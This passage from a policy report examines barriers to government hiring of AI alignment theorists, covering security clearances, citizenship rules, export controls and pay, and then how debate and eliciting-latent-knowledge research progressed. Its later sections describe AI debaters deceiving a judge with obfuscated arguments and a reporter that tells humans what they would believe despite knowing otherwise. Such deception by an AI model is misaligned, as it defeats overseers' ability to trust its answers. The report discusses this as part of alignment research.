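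The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimated that about 80 percent of people start work after a preliminary decision, before the full process is finished, although only about half of agencies had supplied data. Until a recruit has at least temporary access, she can do only unclassified work. This limits a theorist less than most people, because she can begin with public papers and a whiteboard. But she might spend four months on a problem that her new colleagues have already solved in secret.

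The clearance queue can still slow hiring across an agency. In September 2026, the acting head of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, said it had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

### What excludes a candidate and what counts against her

Apart from the citizenship requirement, the ban on drug users is the exclusion most likely to affect this research community. Congress forbids agencies to give a clearance to anyone who currently uses illegal drugs or is addicted to them. Federal law determines which drugs count as illegal, so a Californian who uses cannabis legally under state law is still ineligible.

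Past drug use does not automatically disqualify a candidate. Adjudicators consider how recent and frequent it was and whether the candidate is likely to start again. Somebody who tried psychedelics at university eight years ago is unlikely to be refused for it, provided she answers truthfully. Lying on the form is a crime, and it can lead to a refusal even if the drug use would not have. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned that the drug rules may disqualify or discourage experts, especially from places like Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. Agencies also interpret the standards differently, so one might accept a history that another rejects.

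Adjudicators also consider how close a candidate's foreign contacts are, which countries they involve, and whether someone there could use the relationship to pressure her. A co-author in Toronto would rarely matter much, but parents in Shanghai could. Dual citizenship doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate or require her to give up her other passport. Hiding it, or acting in ways that put another country's interests first, would hurt her chances.

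Two less obvious guidelines could also affect alignment researchers. The guideline on outside activities covers paid or voluntary work for foreign organisations, and for any organisation that analyses or publishes on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. A theorist who mentors students for a British non-profit would probably be asked about it and might have to stop. The guideline on protected information also covers companies' confidential material, so a former employee who leaked a laboratory's safety documents could have trouble getting a clearance, even if she had good reasons.

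The number of candidates who fail is hard to determine because the council's quarterly reports cover processing times, backlogs and rejected forms, but not refused clearances. A refusal rate would understate the effect anyway, because it omits people who withdraw or never apply. The council concedes that "many otherwise qualified candidates" have given up on government work to avoid the vetting, but gives no estimate. This somewhat supports the recruitment premise, but it concerns government workers generally, and a theorist who badly wanted the post might put up with much more than other applicants would.

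### The citizenship rule

Under a 1995 presidential order, only US citizens can hold a full clearance. This excludes permanent residents, no matter how long they have lived in the country.

The order's main exception lets an agency give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project, if the agency has a compelling reason. The agency must be able to investigate the last ten years of her life. She can see only what the United States would release to her own country, so a British theorist could see more than a Chinese one. For contractors' staff, such access stops at Secret. An agency might argue that a leading theorist has the required expertise, but she still couldn't see anything above her limit, possibly including the results her colleagues most wanted her to check.

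Unclassified government jobs don't always require citizenship. LawAI notes that a special hiring route called Schedule A lets agencies employ non-citizens when they can't find a qualified citizen. But annual spending laws generally stop agencies from paying non-citizens who work in the continental United States. Exceptions include permanent residents seeking citizenship.

These rules exclude a large part of the field, although nobody seems to have counted how many alignment theorists are citizens. The closest measure is probably LawAI's figure, taken from a White House report, that non-citizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022. Some of them will have become citizens since. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or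 foreign-educated. That group includes naturalised citizens and some Americans who studied abroad, so the estimate overstates how many people the citizenship rule excludes.

China is the largest source of foreign-trained talent. According to a count that Just Security also cites, 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS in 2024, had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Chinese-born theorists who have become US citizens can hold clearances, but their relatives may make the foreign-influence guideline hard to satisfy.

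A permanent resident can usually apply for citizenship after five years. Approvals fell by 72 percent in the first eight months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, and the average wait approached 13 months, according to Hindustan Times' *US citizenship approvals plunge 72%; with staggering 13-month average wait time* (2026), which relied on a Washington Post investigation. At that pace, a theorist who applied for citizenship and then for a Top Secret clearance would need about a year and a half in total.

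### Nationality limits on unclassified work

Some members of Congress want to restrict foreigners' access to government laboratories even when the work isn't secret. In January 2026 Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republican senators wrote to the energy secretary about the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's AI programme. They asked him to ban Chinese nationals from every national laboratory's sites, information and technology. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, according to the senators, up to 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, had been approved for access in recent years.

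The senators argued that screeners were overwhelmed and couldn't identify members of the Chinese Communist Party. They also argued that Beijing could force even scientists with no links to it to hand over what they had learned. If that second argument is right, no investigation could clear a Chinese citizen, because the problem is what her government might do later. As historical evidence, the newspaper cited espionage in the 1990s, through which the CIA believed the United States had lost secrets about all its deployed nuclear warheads. That is a serious precedent for weapons design, but it has less bearing on a definition of deception that the laboratory intends to publish.

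Under such a ban, a Chinese theorist couldn't attend an open alignment seminar at a national laboratory. NSDD-189, the policy on fundamental research, wouldn't help her much, because it limits how agencies control research results but doesn't give anyone a right to attend. The senators' letter was a request that a department could ignore, but it shows how a nationality rule might be extended from secret work to open work.

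The export-control law that can restrict a university seminar also applies to private companies. It treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". If a company in San Francisco lets an Indian engineer read controlled code, it may need the same licence it would need to send that code to India. Permanent residents don't count as foreigners under this rule, so it affects fewer people than the citizenship requirement for clearances.

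On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The department said the company needed a licence to transfer either model to another country or to any foreign person, including one in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, but it could impose them on another model.

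The episode lasted 18 days and affected access to models, not papers. A theorist could have kept working on a proof, but a foreign colleague would have been unable to run experiments on Mythos 5. Even so, it weakens the contrast between government posts and company jobs. The Information reported, according to Just Security, that officials had also discussed barring foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after companies objected.

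Just Security argues for vetting based on each person's access. Most employees would need only a basic check, while anyone able to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) would need something close to a government clearance. Aerospace and semiconductor firms already manage foreign staff in a similar way. Some cases would still require a separate licence for each person, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until the licence is granted. For technical data under the separate rules on military exports, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A company might therefore have to keep a Chinese researcher off tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, though not off alignment theory.

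### Could an agency bring theorists in faster?

LawAI's study found that the government mostly couldn't bring in outside experts fast enough for an AI emergency, when it might need them within days. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, and the clearance process either follows hiring or runs alongside it. According to LawAI, a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more.

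The study singled out three hiring routes, which would suit different theorists:

- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or an eligible non-profit can lend an employee to an agency and share the cost. For-profit companies can't take part, so the route is open to a professor but not to someone at OpenAI.
- An agency can appoint an outside expert or consultant from anywhere, but she can't do work that its regular employees already do. That could become awkward once the agency had its own theory team.
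- Schedule A allows several kinds of temporary appointment. University faculty can work up to 130 days a year, and some fellowships can last four years. For a critical need, an agency can hire someone for 30 days and extend that once by another 30.

LawAI thought the 30-day appointments might conceivably take only days or a couple of weeks to arrange in an emergency, though clearances would still cause delay. Two months is enough for a theorist to find a flaw in someone else's safety argument, but very little for original conceptual work.

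Conflict-of-interest law can also keep experts out. Officials commit a crime if they take part in a government matter that directly affects their own financial interests, so a theorist who still owned shares in Anthropic might have to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of any decision about its models. People who expect to work no more than 130 days a year can qualify for somewhat looser ethics rules, but the ban on taking part in such matters still applies to them.

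LawAI's most ambitious recommendation was a national reserve of AI experts whom the government would clear in advance, train together and call up when needed. LawAI also suggested keeping contractors on retainer so they could get cleared before a crisis. An agency would have to reconcile that with the rule against caches of cleared employees, perhaps by showing that its emergency plans created a definite need.

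The study was about emergencies, and a standing alignment programme has different problems. Six months of vetting matters little for a theorist who will stay for five years, but if the government starts the programme late, with advanced systems perhaps two years away, vetting could use up a quarter of the time available.

### The British levels

Britain has four main levels of vetting. The lowest, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), is a pre-employment check on identity, right to work, recent jobs and unspent criminal convictions. It isn't formally a clearance, but it is enough for most civil servants.

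The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) is for people who work near public figures or could obtain information useful to terrorists, and it normally requires three years' residence in Britain. The Security Check (SC) allows regular access to Secret information and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret. It adds a check on finances and normally requires five years' residence. Developed Vetting (DV), for regular access to Top Secret, involves a long interview about the candidate's private life and normally requires ten years' residence.

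An employer has to sponsor the candidate, as in America. When the National Audit Office reviewed the central vetting service in 2023, the service aimed to finish most CTC and SC cases within 25 working days and most DV cases within 95, but it had been missing its targets.

The residence periods give investigators a record to check, so departments can sometimes accept a shorter stay if they can get reliable information from abroad. A foreign citizen can hold SC, although departments reserve some posts for British nationals and the intelligence agencies are stricter. The civil service also has its own nationality rules, which admit British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans but exclude most Americans and Chinese citizens unless a department obtains special permission. An Indian theorist who had lived in London for six years could therefore qualify for work in Britain that she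 could not do in Washington without becoming a US citizen.

### A team of ten

This section follows ten invented theorists whom an American agency recruits for a project with a Top Secret core and some unclassified work around it. They illustrate how the rules apply and aren't a representative sample of the field. Month one begins when the agency completes the hiring paperwork.

| Theorist | When she could start |
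|---|---|
| Citizen with a Top Secret clearance from another agency | Month one, with secret work as soon as the new agency accepts her clearance |
| Citizen with a simple history | Month one on unclassified work; secret work with temporary access or after about five to eight months |
| Another citizen with a simple history | The same |
| Citizen who stopped using psychedelics a year ago | After clearance, if adjudicators accept that she has stopped |
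| Naturalised citizen with parents in Shanghai | After clearance, which may be slow and could fail |
| Dual American and British citizen with a Canadian partner | After clearance, probably without great difficulty |
| Citizen who uses cannabis weekly and won't stop | Never |
| Indian citizen with US permanent residence | Only after becoming an American and then getting a clearance |
| British citizen on a work visa | Never with a full clearance; limited access is possible |
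| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Never, in practice |

The agency has three people in month one, and perhaps only one of them can read the secret material at first. If every pending case succeeds, it has six people by about month eight. The other four remain outside the secret core unless something changes, and one of them might be the person whose ideas the project was meant to develop.

Transferring an existing clearance can take a day within the Defense Department, but LawAI found that transferring one between agencies can take weeks or months. The theorist at the top of the table might therefore spend her first weeks reading public papers with the other two.

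Keeping the theory outside the secret core would help most of these candidates. The three citizens whose clearances might be slow could probably start much sooner, though some unclassified posts also involve background checks. The Indian theorist could join if the agency found no qualified citizen and she was seeking citizenship. The British and Chinese theorists would probably need to work through a university grant, since the agency couldn't normally pay them as staff. The change wouldn't help the cannabis user get a federal job, because federal staff may not use illegal drugs even in unclassified posts.

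In Britain, the result would depend mostly on where the ten had lived. If they had all lived there for only the last six years, they would meet the usual residence period for SC, whatever their nationality, but not the longer one for DV.

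## How does government pay compare with what alignment theorists can earn elsewhere?

Governments pay alignment researchers about as much as universities and ordinary nonprofits do, and sometimes more. AI companies often pay about twice the salary and give shares as well. Since 2026, one well-funded nonprofit has offered theorists more than an American agency can normally pay anyone.

### The American scale and its ceiling

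Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a national scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. An employee gets a base rate plus a locality payment that depends on where she works. Presidents usually set the yearly increase by executive order. For 2026 it was 1.0 percent, according to the Office of Personnel Management's memo *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*.

NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) lists base pay of $126,384 to $164,301 for grade 15, the highest grade on the General Schedule. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) lists a locality payment of 33.94 percent for Washington, which raises starting pay for grade 15 there to about $169,300. The same payment would raise the top step to about $220,000, but Congress has capped General Schedule salaries with locality pay at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for cabinet secretaries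 and other senior appointees. Level IV is $197,200, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026).

In Washington, grade 15 reaches the $197,200 ceiling at the sixth step, so the last five steps all pay the same. In Dallas, where the locality payment is smaller, only the last three steps pay the same, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). The ceiling is no higher in San Francisco, where an agency would be competing with the AI companies. The Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, uses broad pay bands for some of its staff, but the highest band in its *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) also ends at $197,200.

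Few theorists would start at the maximum salary. Someone a few years past her doctorate might enter at the bottom of grade 13, which pays about $121,800 in Washington. An agency can start an unusually well-qualified recruit at a higher step.

Agencies can pay more in several ways. They can create a "scientific or professional" post for a researcher who manages nobody. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) gives a range of $151,661 to $228,000 for these posts, but the maximum falls to $209,600 if the agency lacks a certified performance appraisal system. Senior managers have the same limits. For a few posts that need exceptional expertise, OPM can approve "critical pay" of up to $253,100, a cabinet secretary's salary, and the president can approve more. Agencies can also pay recruitment and retention bonuses, but a General Schedule employee's total pay for the year can't exceed $253,100.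 Congress has given some agencies, including DARPA, separate authority to pay technical experts.

A professor who only advises the government earns much less from it. NIST, CAISI's parent body, pays outside experts up to $629.84 a day on its published scale. At that rate, she would earn about $82,000 for 130 days of work, the usual limit for the looser ethics rules.

### The British grades and the technical allowance

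In Britain, departments set pay for most civil-service grades within annual government limits. The civil service also has a special pay framework for digital and data specialists. UK AISI goes outside that framework for its researchers and adds a large technical allowance to their base salary.

The figures below come from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an August 2026 notice for researchers whose ideas don't fit its existing teams. The last column shows the institute's contribution to each employee's pension, which is 28.97 percent of base salary and comes on top of it.

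| Level | Salary | Base | Allowance | Pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

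A theorist at Level 7 gets a salary of £145,000 and a package worth about £166,600. Without the allowance, her salary would fall by almost half, to £74,605, and her package would be worth about £96,200. The pension contribution would stay the same because the allowance doesn't count towards her pension. If it did, the contribution would be about £42,000.

She can't spend the pension contribution now. The main civil-service scheme pays a retirement income rather than building up a pot of savings, and a year at Level 7 would add about £1,700 to her annual pension.

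When base pay rises, the allowance also falls, so the total stays the same. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertised Level 7 at the same £145,000, but with a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. By August, the base had risen by 8.5 percent and the allowance had fallen by the same amount in pounds. The maximum was already £145,000 in October 2025, when the institute advertised for an alignment *Research Manager* (2025).

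### What other employers advertise

The table below compares salaries for similar work, mostly from 2026 job advertisements. The company jobs are OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*. The nonprofit jobs are Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* and FAR.AI's *Research Scientist*. The table also includes a research job at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (UC Berkeley, 2026) and one in fundamental research at The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI.

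| Post | Advertised salary | Shares as well? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, San Francisco | $295,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, London | £260,000–£370,000 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, United States | $174,000–$253,000, plus a 15% target bonus | Yes |
| Resolution, Berkeley | $236,000–$930,000 | No |
| FAR.AI, Berkeley or remote | $120,000–$190,000 | No |
| UC Berkeley | $124,200–$156,000 | No |
| The Alan Turing Institute, London | £96,000–£115,000 | No |

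The Anthropic post is the best same-city comparison with UK AISI, and even its minimum pay is £115,000 more than AISI's maximum. A January 2026 copy of the advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London*, offered £250,000 to £270,000. The top of Anthropic's range then rose by £100,000 in about half a year, while the top of AISI's stayed the same.

These figures leave out the shares, whose value the advertisements don't give. Employees usually receive them over several years, and someone who leaves early loses those not yet received. For a researcher already at a company, that loss could matter more than the cut in salary. A DeepMind engineer on $174,000 has a smaller salary than a federal employee at the General Schedule ceiling, but probably not a smaller total income once shares are included.

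Many theorists couldn't easily get the company jobs anyway. Anthropic wants people who build and run machine-learning experiments, and it conducts every interview for the London post in the programming language Python. OpenAI looks for someone who can turn a vague question about a model's behaviour into an experiment. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the companies do hardly any theory. A mathematician who took one of these posts might have to change fields.

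For a theorist who already accepts academic or nonprofit pay, the last three rows of the table are more relevant, and government pay compares well with them. Level 7 at AISI pays £30,000 more than the top of the Turing Institute's range, though without the technical allowance it would pay over £21,000 less than the bottom of that range. In Washington, even the first step of grade 15 pays more than the maximum for the Berkeley post, which also lasts only a year unless the university extends it. However, these are posts for research staff. A tenured professor may earn more and would be reluctant to give up her job security.

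### How one nonprofit changed the comparison

Resolution, founded in 2026 by former UK AISI alignment researchers and the nonprofit Timaeus, pays far more than that. Its philosophy programme is closer to conceptual alignment work than the company posts are. The work includes figuring out what honesty means for a model and which kinds of reasoning researchers can safely delegate to one. New researchers who can run a well-defined project typically start at $236,000 or $346,000. Those at the next level, who can lead a broader area, earn $451,000.

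Irving, now Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he hoped to recruit strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists, and that "we can pay them well". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts its pay well above academic and nonprofit norms, though it won't match the shares that the leading AI companies offer. The grant has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

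Resolution's lowest salary in Berkeley is higher than the $228,000 maximum for a federal scientific post. At Resolution's second level, a theorist would earn almost $149,000 more than the General Schedule allows. Even critical pay wouldn't match that salary without the president's approval.

The pay gap is smaller for someone who wants to stay in London. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer*, another Resolution vacancy, allows remote work only in exceptional cases, with salaries of $141,000 at the lowest level and $208,000 at the next. At $1.33 to the pound, those are about £106,000 and £156,000, close to AISI's Levels 5 and 7. More senior remote staff would earn well above AISI's maximum.

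Resolution is only one employer and so far depends on a single funder, so its salaries may not last. But at its launch, Resolution said it hoped to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. In a field with so few theorists, an employer of that size could change what the best of them expect to earn.

### Conflicts of interest

American conflict-of-interest law could make a researcher sell her AI company shares, get a waiver or recuse herself. It also counts the holdings of her spouse and minor children, and the interests of any company with which she is negotiating for a job. Ethics rules exempt small holdings in listed companies but not in private ones, whose shares can also be hard to sell.

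How much this matters depends on her work. The law covers matters that focus on particular companies or a small, identifiable group of them. A general definition of deception probably isn't such a matter, so a theorist with Anthropic shares could usually work on one. The restriction would apply if her agency asked her to judge whether a new Anthropic model met the definition. For her first year she would also normally have to stay out of matters in which her former employer was a party, even if she owned no shares in it.

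If she does have to sell, the federal ethics office can issue a certificate that lets her postpone capital gains tax, provided she gets it before selling and reinvests the money in permitted assets such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds.

A separate law stops outsiders from supplementing a federal employee's salary for her government work, so neither her old company nor a foundation could pay her the difference between $197,200 and what Resolution offers. Congress exempted short-term appointees who qualify for the looser ethics rules, and it lets universities keep paying staff they lend to an agency.

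British civil servants must declare shares that they or their close relatives own if they could use their official position to further those holdings. Their department can then tell them to keep, sell or otherwise manage the shares. These rules are a condition of employment, and breaking them is not a specific criminal offence, so the department has more freedom to find a solution that suits a particular researcher.

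### Moving on afterwards

American law mainly restricts whom former officials may lobby, not where they may work. A former official can never represent another person or organisation before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which she took a substantial part. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under her responsibility during her last year in government. A theorist could therefore leave a federal agency and immediately start alignment research at OpenAI, though she would have had to stay out of the agency's work involving OpenAI while negotiating for the job.

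Higher-paid officials can't try to influence their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after they leave. The rule covers those whose base salary is at least 86.5 percent of level II of the Executive Schedule, or $197,220 in 2026. General Schedule staff earn less than that, but the rule would apply to a theorist paid $228,000 in a scientific post. She could probably still explain a proof to her old colleagues, because an exception lets former officials share purely scientific or technical information if they follow the agency's procedures.

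In Britain, senior civil servants need approval for most outside jobs they take within two years of leaving. More junior staff need it only in some cases, such as when they dealt with the new employer officially or saw its competitors' confidential information. UK AISI tests companies' models before release, so a theorist who had helped with those tests might need permission to join one of the companies. Her old department could ask her to wait, or let her start at once on condition that she didn't lobby the government. Someone who had worked only on published theory would be less likely to need permission.

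### Whom would pay deter?

Pay would be most likely to deter a senior researcher at an AI company. She could lose more than half her salary as well as any shares she hadn't yet received. A junior theorist on a one-year university contract might get a raise by joining the government.

Government pay also rises less with seniority. AISI's highest salary is about twice its lowest, whereas Resolution's is about four times its lowest. This affects leading researchers, whom the recruitment premise is about, more than it does their students. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI finds it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior researchers, but he didn't say pay was the reason.

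Some theorists chose universities over better-paid jobs they could have had at AI companies, so government pay alone probably wouldn't deter them. But Resolution may attract the same people, because it offers more money, lets them keep doing theory, and plans to publish openly by default after checking for dual-use results.

Paying ten theorists at Resolution's second level would cost an American agency about $1.5 million a year more than paying them at the General Schedule ceiling. A national programme could easily afford that, but the agency would need special permission to pay such salaries, or would have to leave the theorists on another employer's payroll.

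## How much does conceptual alignment work depend on open discussion?

Conceptual alignment work seems to depend more on reaching the right critics than on having a public website. In the best-documented line of work, a small group inside one company had the original idea and later found its main flaw. Outsiders mattered most afterwards, when they explained what a proposed fix left unsolved and found a mistake in its proof.

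### A proposal to make AI systems argue

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who all worked at OpenAI, proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judges which agent gave the most true, useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies.

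Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not every argument about every destination. The proposal works only if, in such a game, it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

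Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can check answers to any problem in the larger class NP. If two AIs with unlimited computing power debate before it, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

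One of their examples, counting primes, shows how a weak judge manages this. Alice says how many primes there are below a million and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller figures must be wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half again, and after about 20 rounds a single number is left. The judge only has to add a few figures and check whether one number is prime. But the proof assumes that Bob knows which half is wrong every time.

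The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six pixels of each image identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly. When two competing agents chose the pixels, it identified 88.9 percent. The paper left debates between people for later experiments.

A secret team could have written this proposal, since it came from three colleagues at one company. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Christiano was already writing down related schemes when Irving joined OpenAI in 2017.

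### The flaw that human debaters found

OpenAI then tried debate with people in all the roles. Irving hired Beth Barnes, who ran the experiments. One person defended the right answer to a physics problem, another defended a wrong one, and a judge who didn't know the answer had to choose. Barnes was still at OpenAI when AXRP (2021), a podcast on alignment research, interviewed her that April.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes how the team changed the rules to stop the dishonest debaters from winning in several ways they had found. Some debaters gave evasive answers, so the new rules made them state explicit claims and then moved the debate to one of those claims. Others used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy was to save a copy of the system when it made the statement and let its opponent question the copy, which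 wouldn't know what had been said since.

The team couldn't stop what it called obfuscated arguments. In these, the dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps, and even she doesn't know where they are. Her opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong.

She can build such an argument by picking a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She uses the claim to support her answer, then defends that claim with another chosen the same way. After enough repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

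Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody has published them. A liar who says it has none can pick some number X and claim separately that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could reliably say which, he could find the factors, which he can't do.

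A rule that the accuser must name the faulty step wouldn't help. The honest debater sometimes needs a long argument too, and the liar can reply that it must contain a mistake that she can't find. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who doubts it but can't point to an error. Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would fool anyone in a real debate, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. But as far as they could tell, someone could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

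If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can no longer trust debate on all problems in PSPACE, only on those in a class called MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. In practice, the judge can rely on an argument that is short enough to check or that still holds if a few steps are wrong, but not on a huge argument in which every step matters.

A secret team could have found this flaw as well. Barnes's group worked in quick cycles inside OpenAI, and its physics questions didn't require outside readers. But the group had help from others and thanked 17 people by name, including contractors who took part in the debates. Two researchers outside the company commented on drafts: Irving, who had moved to DeepMind, and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. A classified project could have cleared some of these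 people, but few agencies would wait months to clear someone for a short debating job.

Barnes and Christiano published the problem in December 2020 without a solution. From then on, anyone could work on it, including a secret team.

### A partial repair, and its critics

In 2024 Irving and two DeepMind colleagues, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, published a version of debate that avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form a human can judge. This requirement is a serious drawback because, as the forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the human version can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

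*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to debates that examine only a small part of an argument, but gave the critic an easier job. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were still at Google DeepMind and Irving was at UK AISI, so a government employee helped write the answer to a problem from OpenAI.

The new debate works like this:

1. Alice, the "prover", breaks her claim into smaller claims.
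2. Bob, the "estimator", says how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's number is too high, too low or about right.
4. That claim becomes the new subject, and they repeat the process until the judge can decide the remaining claim directly.

In each round, the judge also checks whether Bob's new numbers fit his earlier estimate of the larger claim. Alice gains points if they are wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they aren't. Each round is worth more than all the earlier ones combined, so Bob can't benefit from an early lie that he has to abandon later.

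Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a hundred steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. In the older game, Bob would have to attack a particular step, and 99 times out of 100 he would pick a sound one and lose. In the new game, he can say that each step is 99 percent likely to be right and that the conclusion is still probably false. Alice then has to find a wrong number and say whether it is too high or too low. Since she doesn't know where the mistake is, she can only guess, and on average she gains almost nothing. The paper proves that Bob can always find suitable numbers without needing much more computing power than Alice.

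A serious limitation of the protocol is that an honest Alice with a correct hundred-step proof would also lose, because the judge couldn't tell her from a dishonest one. She can win only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't overturn the conclusion. An argument based on many independent pieces of evidence can be stable. If no stable argument exists for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't let a liar win.

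Brown-Cohen and Irving explained all this in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a June 2025 Alignment Forum post that drew 17 comments. The highest-rated came from Barnes, who by then ran METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. She admired the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments were a problem. She called the paper's title a bit misleading and later said that the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post. She had wanted a way to tell honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, but this protocol rejects both. Irving agreed with her first comment. The July 2026 version of the paper kept the title, but its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

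Other readers raised questions about the paper's assumptions. One, under the pseudonym Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two debaters were supposed to be similar systems with access to the same rules of thumb. He was surprised that the paper never used the word "heuristic" to explain this, and suggested that the authors had taken the assumption for granted for years. Another reader asked about judges with a consistent bias, and Irving conceded that this could make the whole method unsafe. He already knew about both issues, so the questions probably did more to improve the explanation than the theory.

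None of the 17 comments pointed out that the main theorem was wrong. The authors had defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one claim is true given that others are) when they needed the probability of each claim separately. Three university researchers, Lijie Chen at Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun in Austin, found and fixed the error. They became co-authors, and the July 2026 version credits them with the correction.

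A classified team could have invented this protocol from the published papers, and might have caught the error if it employed enough complexity theorists. But if officials had classified the first draft, Barnes couldn't have told the authors that they had answered a narrower question than hers, and the three academics would never have seen the theorem. Any safety argument the programme based on that theorem would have been flawed too.

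The discussion was also slow. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that he hadn't fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years earlier, although he had commented on drafts of the 2020 post. He said the field still had no good solution. New papers keep building on earlier published work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops another set of rules, starting from Barnes's problem and the prover-estimator protocol, while *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for more emphasis in the theory on how AI systems learn. A secret team can use both papers, but the next paper won't include the team's own improvements.

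### What a public contest added

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, tested more directly what outsiders can contribute. In December 2021 it published a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to tell people what it knows.

ARC's "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows it, but the system's internal predictions reflect the theft. The developers train a "reporter", a component meant to answer questions based on those predictions. One possible reporter does this, while another gives the answers that a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answers in every case that people can check, so ordinary training can't be relied on to produce the honest one.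 ARC proposed a training strategy, described a situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter, and then tried again with a new strategy.

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes to anyone who could suggest a strategy without an obvious counterexample. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus $1,000 each to another 24 entrants, for a total of $274,000.

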